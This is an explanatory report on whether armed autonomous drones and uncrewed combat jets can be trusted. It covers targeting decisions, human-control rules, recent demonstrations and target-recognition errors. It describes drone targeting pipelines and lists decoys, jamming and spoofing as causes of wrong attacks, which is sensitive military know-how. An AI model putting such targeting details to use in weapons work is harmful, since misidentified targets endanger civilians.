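# Trusting machine decisions in armed unmanned aircraft: will autonomous weapons do what they were designed to do?

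## What does it mean to trust an armed aircraft that makes its own decisions?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Some armed unmanned aircraft now fully or partly fit this definition. They find, choose or attack targets without a person approving each step, and they do so on incomplete information. Military organisations usually discuss the worry this causes as a matter of trust. Some of the disagreement about these aircraft arises because people use "trust" to mean several different things.

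In one possible mission, a commander sends an unmanned aircraft to destroy an air-defence radar, with a plan that gives the radar's type and rough position. On the way in, enemy jamming cuts the data link, so nobody at base can see what the sensors detect or send new orders. When the aircraft arrives, its receiver detects two emitters instead of the one in the plan. The second could be another radar of the same type, a decoy, or a civilian transmitter with a similar signal. The aircraft has fuel for a few more minutes. Its software can direct it to attack one emitter, attack both, or return to base.

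The mission is invented, but planners have long considered similar ones. An early National Academies study of naval unmanned combat aircraft listed the suppression of enemy air defences among its twelve candidate missions, and assumed an enemy that could cut off satellite communications completely. According to European Security & Defence's *Taking Flight* (2021), Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, thinks such aircraft are a sensible investment for wars between states only if they can detect, classify, prioritise and engage targets without real-time human control.

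Someone who asks whether the commander can trust this aircraft might mean any of three things:

1. *Does the aircraft meet its specification*, the written statement of what it must and must not do? Suppose the specification tells it to attack the strongest signal of the right type within two kilometres of the planned position. If it does that, the answer is yes, whatever was sending the signal.
2. *Does the specification express what the commander wanted?* The commander wanted one particular radar gone, because other aircraft will fly past it tomorrow. If the enemy has set up a decoy with a stronger signal, a flawless aircraft destroys the decoy and the radar survives.
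3. *Does the aircraft harm anything else?* It might hit the right radar and also kill the family in the house beside it, which nobody knew about when they wrote the orders.

A good answer to one of these questions guarantees little about the others. For example, a software fault that sends the aircraft home early is a failure on the first question but hurts nobody.

US policy groups different kinds of error under the same terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that the weapon's commanders or operators had not meant to hit, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Its definition of "failure" is broader and includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. So an aircraft that attacks a decoy has failed in the department's sense, even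 if it followed its specification.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised

The department sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still perform tasks such as tracking and identifying targets, ranking the selected ones and timing the shot by itself. An autonomous weapon also selects the targets. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

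Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. If the operator in the radar mission selected the radar at a given position, the weapon is semi-autonomous and may not attack any other emitter. If the order was to destroy any radar of that type in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator chose a category and left the choice of target to the software. The same airframe could be either, depending on the mode its operators intend to use.

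People in the field often describe human control by where the person stands in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The machine waits for a human *in* the loop to choose or approve the target. A human *on* the loop watches and can intervene while the machine carries on by itself. When the human is *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene. Losing the data link in mid-flight can take the human from on the loop to out of it, with no change to the aircraft's software.

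Under the directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that match the operator's intentions must either end the engagement or get further operator input. Without a link to the operator, it can only end the engagement. But the rule helps only if the software detects that something is wrong. A program that looks for the strongest matching signal may find one and continue the engagement.

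Taking the human out of the loop is not always alarming. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) gives the F-16's ground-collision system as an example of full autonomy. The system monitors for an impending impact, takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back to the pilot. Its function is narrow, and the right action is nearly always the same. The radar mission is harder because the decision is broader. The two-emitter problem is entirely a matter of mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out the task, rather than flight autonomy, which flies the aircraft.

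Writers also distinguish autonomy from automation. The Air Force's 2015 report describes traditional automation as limited to the specific actions its designers gave it, and autonomy as able to respond to situations they neither programmed nor anticipated. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) records the British Ministry of Defence's stricter definition, under which an autonomous system is "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction". A simple missile that circles until it detects any radar and then dives at it would probably count as autonomous under the American definition but not the British one. Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which seems right for engineering, but a legal or policy rule still needs a cutoff.

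### Trust and trustworthiness

The first two questions correspond to what engineers call *verification* and *validation*. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system serves its real purpose. The question about harm falls partly under each. The people who write the specification can prohibit the dangers they foresee, and others can verify that the system meets those prohibitions. Any other dangers will be discovered only in realistic trials or in use.

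A commander also relies on the aircraft to carry out its mission. An aircraft that always turned for home would never attack the wrong target, but it would not do its job either. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification* therefore asks that certification show competence at mission tasks as well as safety. The Department of Defense similarly says that by minimising failure it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

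An armed aircraft's *trustworthiness* is how far it deserves to be relied on, while trust is how far the people around it do rely on it. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the other. For example, Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that US service members' trust in partnering with AI systems rests on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. This finding helps predict whether troops will use a machine, but it does not show whether they should.

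Trust is *calibrated* when reliance matches what the system can do. The Air Force's 2015 report places calibrated trust between over-trust, which leads to complacency, and under-trust, which leads people to resist using the system at all. It adds that people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, so a recent fault can affect trust more than a long record of success. The report stresses that trust should depend on the particular task and situation as well as on overall reliability.

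Calibrated trust requires the commander's estimate of how likely the aircraft is to act correctly to be close to the true probability in every situation that matters. An accurate average is not enough, because an enemy can influence which situations come up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the aircraft acts correctly 99% of the time when it meets one emitter and 60% of the time when it meets two. If 95% of the test flights had one emitter and the rest had two, its overall score is 97%. If an enemy then sets out decoys until half of all missions have two emitters, the score falls to just under 80%, even though the aircraft has not changed.

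Krause, drawing on earlier work by Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a related design mismatch between a machine's *self-sufficiency*, meaning its ability to cope unaided, and its *self-directedness*, meaning its freedom to choose for itself. A machine with a lot of freedom but little competence encourages people to trust it too much, while a competent machine with little freedom is underused.

### How the US military arrived at the problem

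Around 2000, trusting such an aircraft seemed to be a matter of flight safety. Bruce Clough, who worked on control systems for unmanned aircraft at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote in *UAV autonomous control system reliability* (Clough, 2000) that the goal was to make the human the strategist, who tells the aircraft what is needed and leaves it to work out how. He wanted these aircraft to be at least as reliable as crewed ones, asked what that could mean with no pilot aboard, and suspected that testing and certification would have to change fundamentally. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Clough, 2002), he described how the human's role was changing from pilot to operator to supervisor and finally to customer. He listed several neglected practical questions, including how to certify a non-deterministic system for flight, since it may not respond the same way each time to the same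 inputs. He also worried that an enemy could attack data links that had become critical to flight.

The US Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), by its Chief Scientist Werner Dahm, called for "certifiable trust in autonomy". It explained that nobody had this because highly adaptive systems can face so many possible inputs that engineers can test only an insignificantly small fraction of them. For example, fifty yes-or-no conditions make about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a simulator running a million of them every second would need some 36 years to finish. Dahm thought that suitable methods might take a decade or more to develop, and he warned that adversaries could field highly adaptive systems without certifying them. FlightGlobal noted at the time that he had ranked this obscure branch of software ahead of directed energy and cruise-missile defence as the key technology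 challenge for airpower.

The Department of Defense issued the original Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It contained a rule written for almost exactly the radar mission, which the Air Force's 2015 report quotes. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its communications must not go on to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule would forbid an attack on the unexpected emitter. It would not help the software work out which of the two emitters was the unexpected one. The 2023 text no longer contains that sentence, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still carries most of its effect. (The directive also sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, which is a separate matter.)

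Mica Endsley, who later held Dahm's post of Chief Scientist, shifted attention from the machine to the person working with it in her 2015 report, *Autonomous Horizons*. She wrote that automation had mostly been brittle, working well in situations its designers had planned for but needing human help in others, so airmen had to know when to rely on it. She also warned that human and machine can end up pursuing different goals, as when a pilot wants to break off a landing and go around while the software is still landing the aircraft. A later briefing of the same title by Zacharias, also a Chief Scientist, gives real accidents of this kind. In one, at Nagoya, the autopilot of a China Airlines Airbus kept flying a go-around while the crew tried to continue the approach, until the aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed. *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones*, in The National Interest,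 reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, drew the same lesson from airliner accidents. The board also wanted machines that could infer a commander's intent in situations that neither designer nor operator had foreseen. Clough and Dahm had mainly asked how to show that an aircraft meets its specification, which does not cover such situations.

### Reliability or understanding

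Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the kind of trust people place in ordinary equipment, which rests only on judging it predictable or reliable, is not enough for autonomous weapons. The trust people place in one another rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call these "thin" and "thick" trust. A soldier with thin trust knows what the trustee will do, but only in familiar contexts. Thick trust includes knowing why the trustee acts, which the soldier can use to form expectations about a new context.

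Their argument goes roughly as follows. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because battlefields change quickly and no training programme can include every case. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to changing circumstances, so it will lack the strong predictability that thin trust requires. Yet soldiers have no insight into its reasons, and current training and procurement do nothing to provide any. Soldiers are left with neither kind of trust, and more autonomy means less trust, at least for the near-future systems the slides cover.

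In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He does not know in advance how it will move or what it will treat as hostile, so to judge whether it will behave well in a surprising situation, he needs to know what it prioritises. In the radar mission, a commander who knows only that the aircraft found the right radar in 97% of trials has little basis for predicting what it will do once a second emitter appears. If the commander also knows that the software ranks avoiding a wrong attack above completing the mission, they can at least guess that the aircraft will return to base.

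The armed forces already use something like both kinds of trust. Costello (2020) points out in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* that the US Navy clears an aircraft for flight through an engineering process of reducing risk, while qualifying a military pilot depends largely on a commanding officer's personal trust in the pilot. Neither process is well suited to an aircraft that takes over the pilot's decisions.

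An engineer who wants only reliability could reasonably reply that knowing a machine's priorities is valuable because it helps predict what the machine will do. "Thick" trust may therefore be just reliability over a wider range of situations, assessed less directly. Nor does anyone need to predict every move. It does not matter which way the robot walks round the room if it never shoots an unarmed person. Designers can also prepare for surprises by specifying a default, such as not firing if the number of emitters differs from the plan. Commanders can decline to send the weapon into situations where there is too little evidence that it is reliable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues similarly that unreliability should affect how, when and where militaries use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them.

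The engineer can add that talking about a machine's values may mislead people. Roff and Danks concede that human notions of reasons, beliefs and desires need not apply to these systems, particularly ones that learn. Zacharias warns that people overestimate a machine's ability when it seems too human. A commander who thought he understood the aircraft could misjudge its reliability more than one who had only its test scores.

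The reply is strong, but its weak point is the default rule, because the aircraft has to recognise when the rule applies. If a decoy drowns out the real radar, the receiver may detect one emitter, as planned, and the default is never triggered. Danks says that the field is good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts but much worse at building ones that can identify which context they are in. If Dahm was right that testers can cover only a small part of the input space, any claim of reliability in untested situations is an extrapolation. Extrapolating requires some account of how the system makes its choices, though the account need not involve anything like beliefs or desires. Such an account is a large part of what Roff and Danks were asking for.

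The two sides differ less in practice than their vocabulary suggests. Roff and Danks offer a conceptual argument, but no experiment showing that people who understand a weapon's priorities are better at predicting what it will do. They do suggest remedies that could be tested, including a specialist handler, as with military dogs, training the machine alongside its whole unit, and a procurement process that ensures everyone involved understands the system. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) takes an engineering approach and reaches a similar position. It proposes that verification and validation should also assess trustworthiness, using information about how the machine works and scenario-based training.

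McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, finds that international talks on regulating these weapons centre on human control and barely consider trusting the system to behave as desired. Danks doubts that people can rely so heavily on control in flight, since an enemy will try hard to trigger any off switch the designers build in. He would have a person examine the system and its context before launch and decide whether to use it, knowing that there may be no way to recall it. In the radar mission, the commander would have to make that decision before anyone knew about the second emitter.

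## Which decisions do armed unmanned aircraft make for themselves today?

Before launching an armed aircraft, a commander needs to know which decisions its software will make. The label "autonomous" is too coarse for this. One aircraft flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target, while on another a pilot steers until the last seconds and software finishes the attack. It helps to split a mission into six steps:

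1. *Flying*: keeping the aircraft in the air and carrying out manoeuvres.
2. *Navigating*: getting to the right area, and finding a new route if the planned one is blocked.
3. *Detecting*: noticing that an object is there.
4. *Identifying*: working out what the object is.
5. *Choosing a target*: deciding which of the identified objects to attack, if any.
6. *Releasing a weapon*: firing a missile or dropping a bomb. A loitering munition, which searches an area with a warhead on board, usually does this by diving at the target.

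Software now handles most of the flying and navigating on armed unmanned aircraft. The aircraft differ most in whether a person or software chooses the target, and there is often little public evidence about that step.

### Weapons that find their own targets

The oldest clear example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the Harpy can detect and attack radars whose locations nobody knew at launch. People decide only when and where to send it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

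The Harpy can do this without modern AI because a working radar transmits. It detects the radar by receiving its signal and identifies it largely by recognising that signal. Choosing a target is hardly a separate step, because the Harpy attacks when the signal matches. If a commander sent such a weapon on the radar mission and the two emitters had similar signals, it would have no basis for choosing the one the commander meant.

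Russia's V2U loitering munition reportedly goes further. Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025 and says it can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. This account rests on intelligence from Ukraine, which has good opportunities to examine Russian drones but is at war with Russia, so it needs independent confirmation. Even an intact V2U would mainly show what its software can do. It would be harder to establish that no person chose the target of a particular strike, because someone could have entered it before launch.

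A similar dispute surrounds the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's second civil war. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that it had attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. Even if the drone attacked without a data link, an operator may have picked the targets before the connection ended.

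### Finishing an attack after jamming cuts the link

Many drones rely on software mainly for the end of an attack. In *terminal guidance*, an operator picks a target and the software then steers the drone into it. For example, a person piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, according to Just Security. The drone's guidance could keep pursuing the selected target if the data link failed.

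Ukraine used more capable software in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact. The software could therefore choose individual targets within a group that a person had selected. This account does not establish how many drones lost contact or ranked targets for themselves during the raid.

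How much the drone decides for itself depends on when jamming cuts the link. If the link fails after an operator has chosen one parked bomber, the software only has to carry out that choice. If it fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or choose one itself. The same terminal guidance software could be used in both cases, but only the first is clearly semi-autonomous.

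The boundary is harder to draw when the target is a group. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. A person selected the group, but the software would have to decide which tanks still count as part of it.

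### Two demonstrations in 2026

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The flight was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme and used software from the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

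People set the mission's parameters in advance, including the kind of vehicle to engage, and someone pressed a button to start the system. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The software decided which object in front of the camera fitted the priorities people had given it. The system is probably an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in American terms, because the operator chose the kind of vehicle but not the individual one.

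In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company explains how a similar system works. It tested that system at Karlskoga, in Sweden, on a different airframe, and Tom's Hardware treats the two demonstrations as separate. The process runs roughly as follows:

- A small image-recognition model labels objects in the camera picture. The test used three types of target: a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle.
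- The software estimates where each object is and averages the estimates over many frames, giving more weight to the confident detections.
- A weighted formula scores all the detected objects, and the one with the highest score becomes the target. The ranking can change in mid-flight if something more valuable appears.
- If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
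- When the camera finds the target again, a control loop steers towards it, correcting the course 30 to 50 times a second.

The position estimate depends on the identification. The drone has no separate range sensor, so it works out distance from how large an object of known size looks in the picture. In the simplest version, distance equals the camera's focal length times the object's real height, divided by its height in the image. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle is 30 pixels tall in the image. If the software takes it for a radar vehicle 3 metres high, it will calculate a distance of 100 metres. But if the object is really a van 2 metres high, it is only 67 metres away. Averaging more frames would not fix this, because the assumed height would be wrong in every frame.

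Scaleout reports that its averaged estimates came within one or two metres of the target's true position. It also acknowledges that fog caused problems for its detection models, and that camouflage or new types of target will make a model perform worse over time if it is not updated. Andreas Hellander, the company's chief executive, also warns in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in the desert will not work well in a city. The company's remedy is to retrain the models often on data from the field.

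All the processing in the ALMA strike took place on board, and Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communications. But according to TechRadar the connection stayed up throughout, so the strike did not show what the drone would do under jamming. Neither account mentions decoys or civilian vehicles on the range, or gives a success rate over repeated flights. BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike, and NATO has placed no procurement order.

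Scout AI, an American startup, used much larger models in its demonstration in central California. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes how the company's planning system, Fury Orchestrator (unrelated to Anduril's Fury aircraft), received a command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and on the drones it carried. These smaller models instructed the software that controls driving and flight. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones. With nobody intervening during the attack, one drone destroyed an unarmed truck by detonating an explosive charge on impact.

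How much the software chose depends on what the command contained. If the command described the truck, a person had already selected the target, and the models only had to plan the approach and find it. If it was a general order to attack enemy vehicles in the area, the models also had to choose the target. The test shows that a chain of large models can turn an instruction into a physical strike. But a single success against an unarmed truck provides little evidence about how often the chain would misread an order, or whether it could tell that truck from a similar one nearby.

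Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, says this adaptability sets the system apart from older ones that follow fixed scripts. His company says its software works under defined rules of engagement and expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this kind of experiment but points out that it is hard to verify that such models are reliable, given that related civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping.

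Drones can also carry out much of an attack autonomously while a person still chooses the targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports a demonstration in which one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their attacks. The drones then found their own way to three separate targets and hit them. The account comes from Auterion, the company that supplied the technology.

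### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the US Air Force's effort to build uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Much more is public about it than about the weapons above, although most of that information comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers. The two designs in the first batch are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which first flew that October. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that both will focus on air-to-air combat at first, and that later batches may add ground attack and electronic warfare.

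Each aircraft runs separate software for flight autonomy and mission autonomy. The mission software turns a person's broad directions into manoeuvres. Taylor (2025), in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*, reports Anduril's claim that even on its early flights the YFQ-44A followed a mission plan with no pilot at the stick and an operator "on the loop".

In February 2026, the Air Force named Collins Aerospace and Shield AI as suppliers of mission software. By then, General Atomics had flown its YFQ-42A with Collins' program, Sidekick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) describes a flight on which Sidekick controlled the aircraft for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. General Atomics says the software carried out these commands "with high accuracy", but did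 not explain in its announcement how it had measured that. The flight showed that the software could interpret orders and direct a jet, but not that it could pick a sensible target.

Shield AI makes broader claims for its own program, Hivemind, which it says can steer around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions without human intervention. Before February, Hivemind had flown on other aircraft, including target drones and a helicopter, but not on the YFQ-44A. By June, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026), Shield AI, Collins and Anduril had all flown their mission software.

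The Air Force wants to be able to move these programs between aircraft. It owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which defines how mission software connects to the rest of the aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), this lets the service upgrade or replace the software without extensive changes to the airframe, and avoid depending on one supplier. The decisions a YFQ-44A makes for itself could therefore change when the Air Force switches software suppliers, and a successful connection through A-GRA does not show that the new program makes good decisions.

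#### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, and *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) stresses that it is separate from the mission software of Collins and Shield AI. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. This type starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model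 of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, those movements produce a different motion from the one intended.

Alexander said that General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, on slower aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The new fighter autopilot had flown about 43. The long record on slower aircraft offered little protection once the company had written new software for the fighter, even though flying is usually the step that people worry about least.

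#### Carrying and firing missiles

In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A was flying with an inert missile as a first step in weapons testing. These were *captive-carry* flights, on which the missile stays attached to the aircraft. The Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) explains that the flights tested the aircraft's structure, its aerodynamics and its compatibility with the weapon. They did not test any decision about whether to fire.

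The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June, along with mission software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may compete to supply the software over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received funding for the first six-month round, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A supplier will earn its full licence fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

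The first missile launch followed in July, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force called this a live-fire test, but *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital. According to Anduril, the aircraft's software received a target track (data on a target's position and movement), an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*).

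The test therefore covered the last step well but barely tested the three before it. It showed that an operator's order could pass through the software and result in a missile launch. Because there was no physical target, it could not show that the YFQ-44A can find an enemy aircraft, distinguish it from a friendly or civilian one, or hit it. Two other countries' uncrewed jets fired at physical targets in December 2025. Turkey's Kizilelma launched a missile at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a jet-powered one with an AIM-120. Those firings are better evidence that uncrewed jets can hit a target, but a target drone on a test range does little to test identification.

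The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders the attack on a particular target and the software then handles the manoeuvring and launch. They would be harder to reconcile if the pilot's parameters could describe a category of target, such as any hostile aircraft in a given area. The July test fits the first reading because it involved a single track and a single order.

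The flights since then have left the rule in place:

- Later in July, YFQ-44As flew beside crewed aircraft in an exercise in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that ground crews practised loading inert missiles and that the combat scenarios were simulated.
- In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one YFQ-44A in flight, and its onboard software worked out the manoeuvres. The combat tasks were again simulated, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.
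- In November, a YFQ-42 launched a missile from its internal weapons bay for the first time. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) presents this as a milestone for stealth and weapons integration, and does not mention a target. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* adds that both types were due to join another exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

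### What the software can do and what it may do

The table shows who or what performs each step.

| System | Flying and navigating | Detecting and identifying | Choosing the target | Releasing the weapon | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Software | Software, from radar signals | Software | Software | Secondary accounts of a weapon long in service |
| V2U | Software, reportedly | Software, reportedly | Software, reportedly | Software, reportedly | Ukrainian intelligence |
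| Spiderweb drones | Pilot, with software after signal loss | Operator and software | Operator picks the group; software can rank within it | Drone detonates on impact | Secondary account of one operation |
| ALMA drone | Software | Software | Software, using priorities people set | Software | Demonstration with a pilot on standby |
| Scout AI drones | Software | Software | Depends on the wording of the command | Software | One reported demonstration |
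| YFQ-44A | Software, following a person's orders | Not tested in the July firing, which used a supplied track | Operator | Operator orders; software carries out | Inert missile, digital target |

Some of these entries describe a choice by the user and could change without new engineering. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. That requirement seems to be at least partly policy.

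The rule for the CCA may be of the same kind. The Air Force's announcements state the rule but not how it is enforced. The software might be unable to fire without an operator's command, or it might be able to fire but lack permission. The difference would matter most under jamming. The announcement of the July firing describes the operator as in command of the aircraft "at all times", but no one can guarantee this against an enemy that attacks data links. If the link failed before the operator had ordered an attack, a CCA that followed the rule would have to hold its fire, even with an enemy fighter in front of it.

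## How could such an aircraft attack something it was not meant to attack?

Even when a person orders an attack on a particular target, software still has to find the object the person meant, follow it and steer the weapon into it. A mistake at any of these steps can send the weapon somewhere else. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists these possible causes of failure: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations.

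Most of these causes can end harmlessly, and they result in an unintended engagement only if the aircraft still attacks. Human error is the easiest to understand. If an operator enters the coordinates of the wrong building, an aircraft that is working perfectly will destroy it. The other causes are less direct.

### Mistaking one object for another

Automatic target recognition usually has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes them as detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which assigns each one to a category. A basic classifier scores every category on its list and outputs the one with the highest score. If the list contains only military vehicles, it will label a cement mixer as one of them. Designers can add a "none of these" option or a minimum score, but then they have to decide how high the minimum should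 be. Systems can also misidentify targets without machine learning, as when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

If real targets are rare, a detector that seldom misclassifies an object can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose an aircraft surveys 10,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets, and its detector flags 99% of the targets and 1% of everything else. It will flag about 20 targets and about 100 other objects, so only about one in six flagged objects will be a valid target.

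The share of alarms that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the fraction of objects that are valid targets, *d* is the fraction of targets the detector flags and *f* is the fraction of other objects it flags. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects this share.

| Case | Valid targets | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
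| Starting case | 20 of 10,000 | 19.8 | 99.8 | 17% |
| Detector finds every target | 20 of 10,000 | 20 | 99.8 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 20 of 10,000 | 19.8 | 10 | 66% |
| Aircraft searches a smaller area | 20 of 500 | 19.8 | 4.8 | 80% |

Finding the last few targets would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all the errors come from the 9,980 other objects. With a tenth of the false alarms, about two in three alarms would be correct. In this example, the commander can raise that share even further with the original detector by sending the aircraft somewhere with less clutter.

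Targets can be very rare in aerial photographs. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used 270,557 test tiles, each 14 metres across, cut from aerial photographs of Utah. Only 1,510 of them, about one in 180, contained a car or other small vehicle. Valid military targets would be even rarer in most places.

Published error rates are easy to misread for this reason. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses the *false discovery rate*, the share of alarms that are wrong. In the starting case, that rate is 83%, while the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm in the same detector is 1%.

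Whether a false alarm leads to an attack depends on how the aircraft responds to its alarms. An aircraft with one warhead that attacks the first object it flags has a five-in-six chance of attacking the wrong one. One that compares all its alarms and attacks the highest-scoring object will probably do better if real targets score higher than false alarms, but a good decoy might score highest.

### Distribution shift

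The error rates in the example would come from tests, and they hold only in similar conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in a learned system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Some of the clearest measurements of its effect involve synthetic aperture radar, which produces an image of the ground from echoes collected along the aircraft's flight path and works at night and through cloud.

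In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and tested ten recognition networks on them. When the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the best network, SARATR-X, identified the right type 96.4% of the time. When it was trained on open sandstone and bare soil and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes, it scored 19.5%. In woodland it scored 2.7%, about what random guessing among 40 types would give. No network scored above 33.6% on the new scenes. After training on views from a single 60-degree sector, SARATR-X scored 26.4% on views from other directions. Changing the radar frequency band reduced its accuracy much less, to 89.2%.

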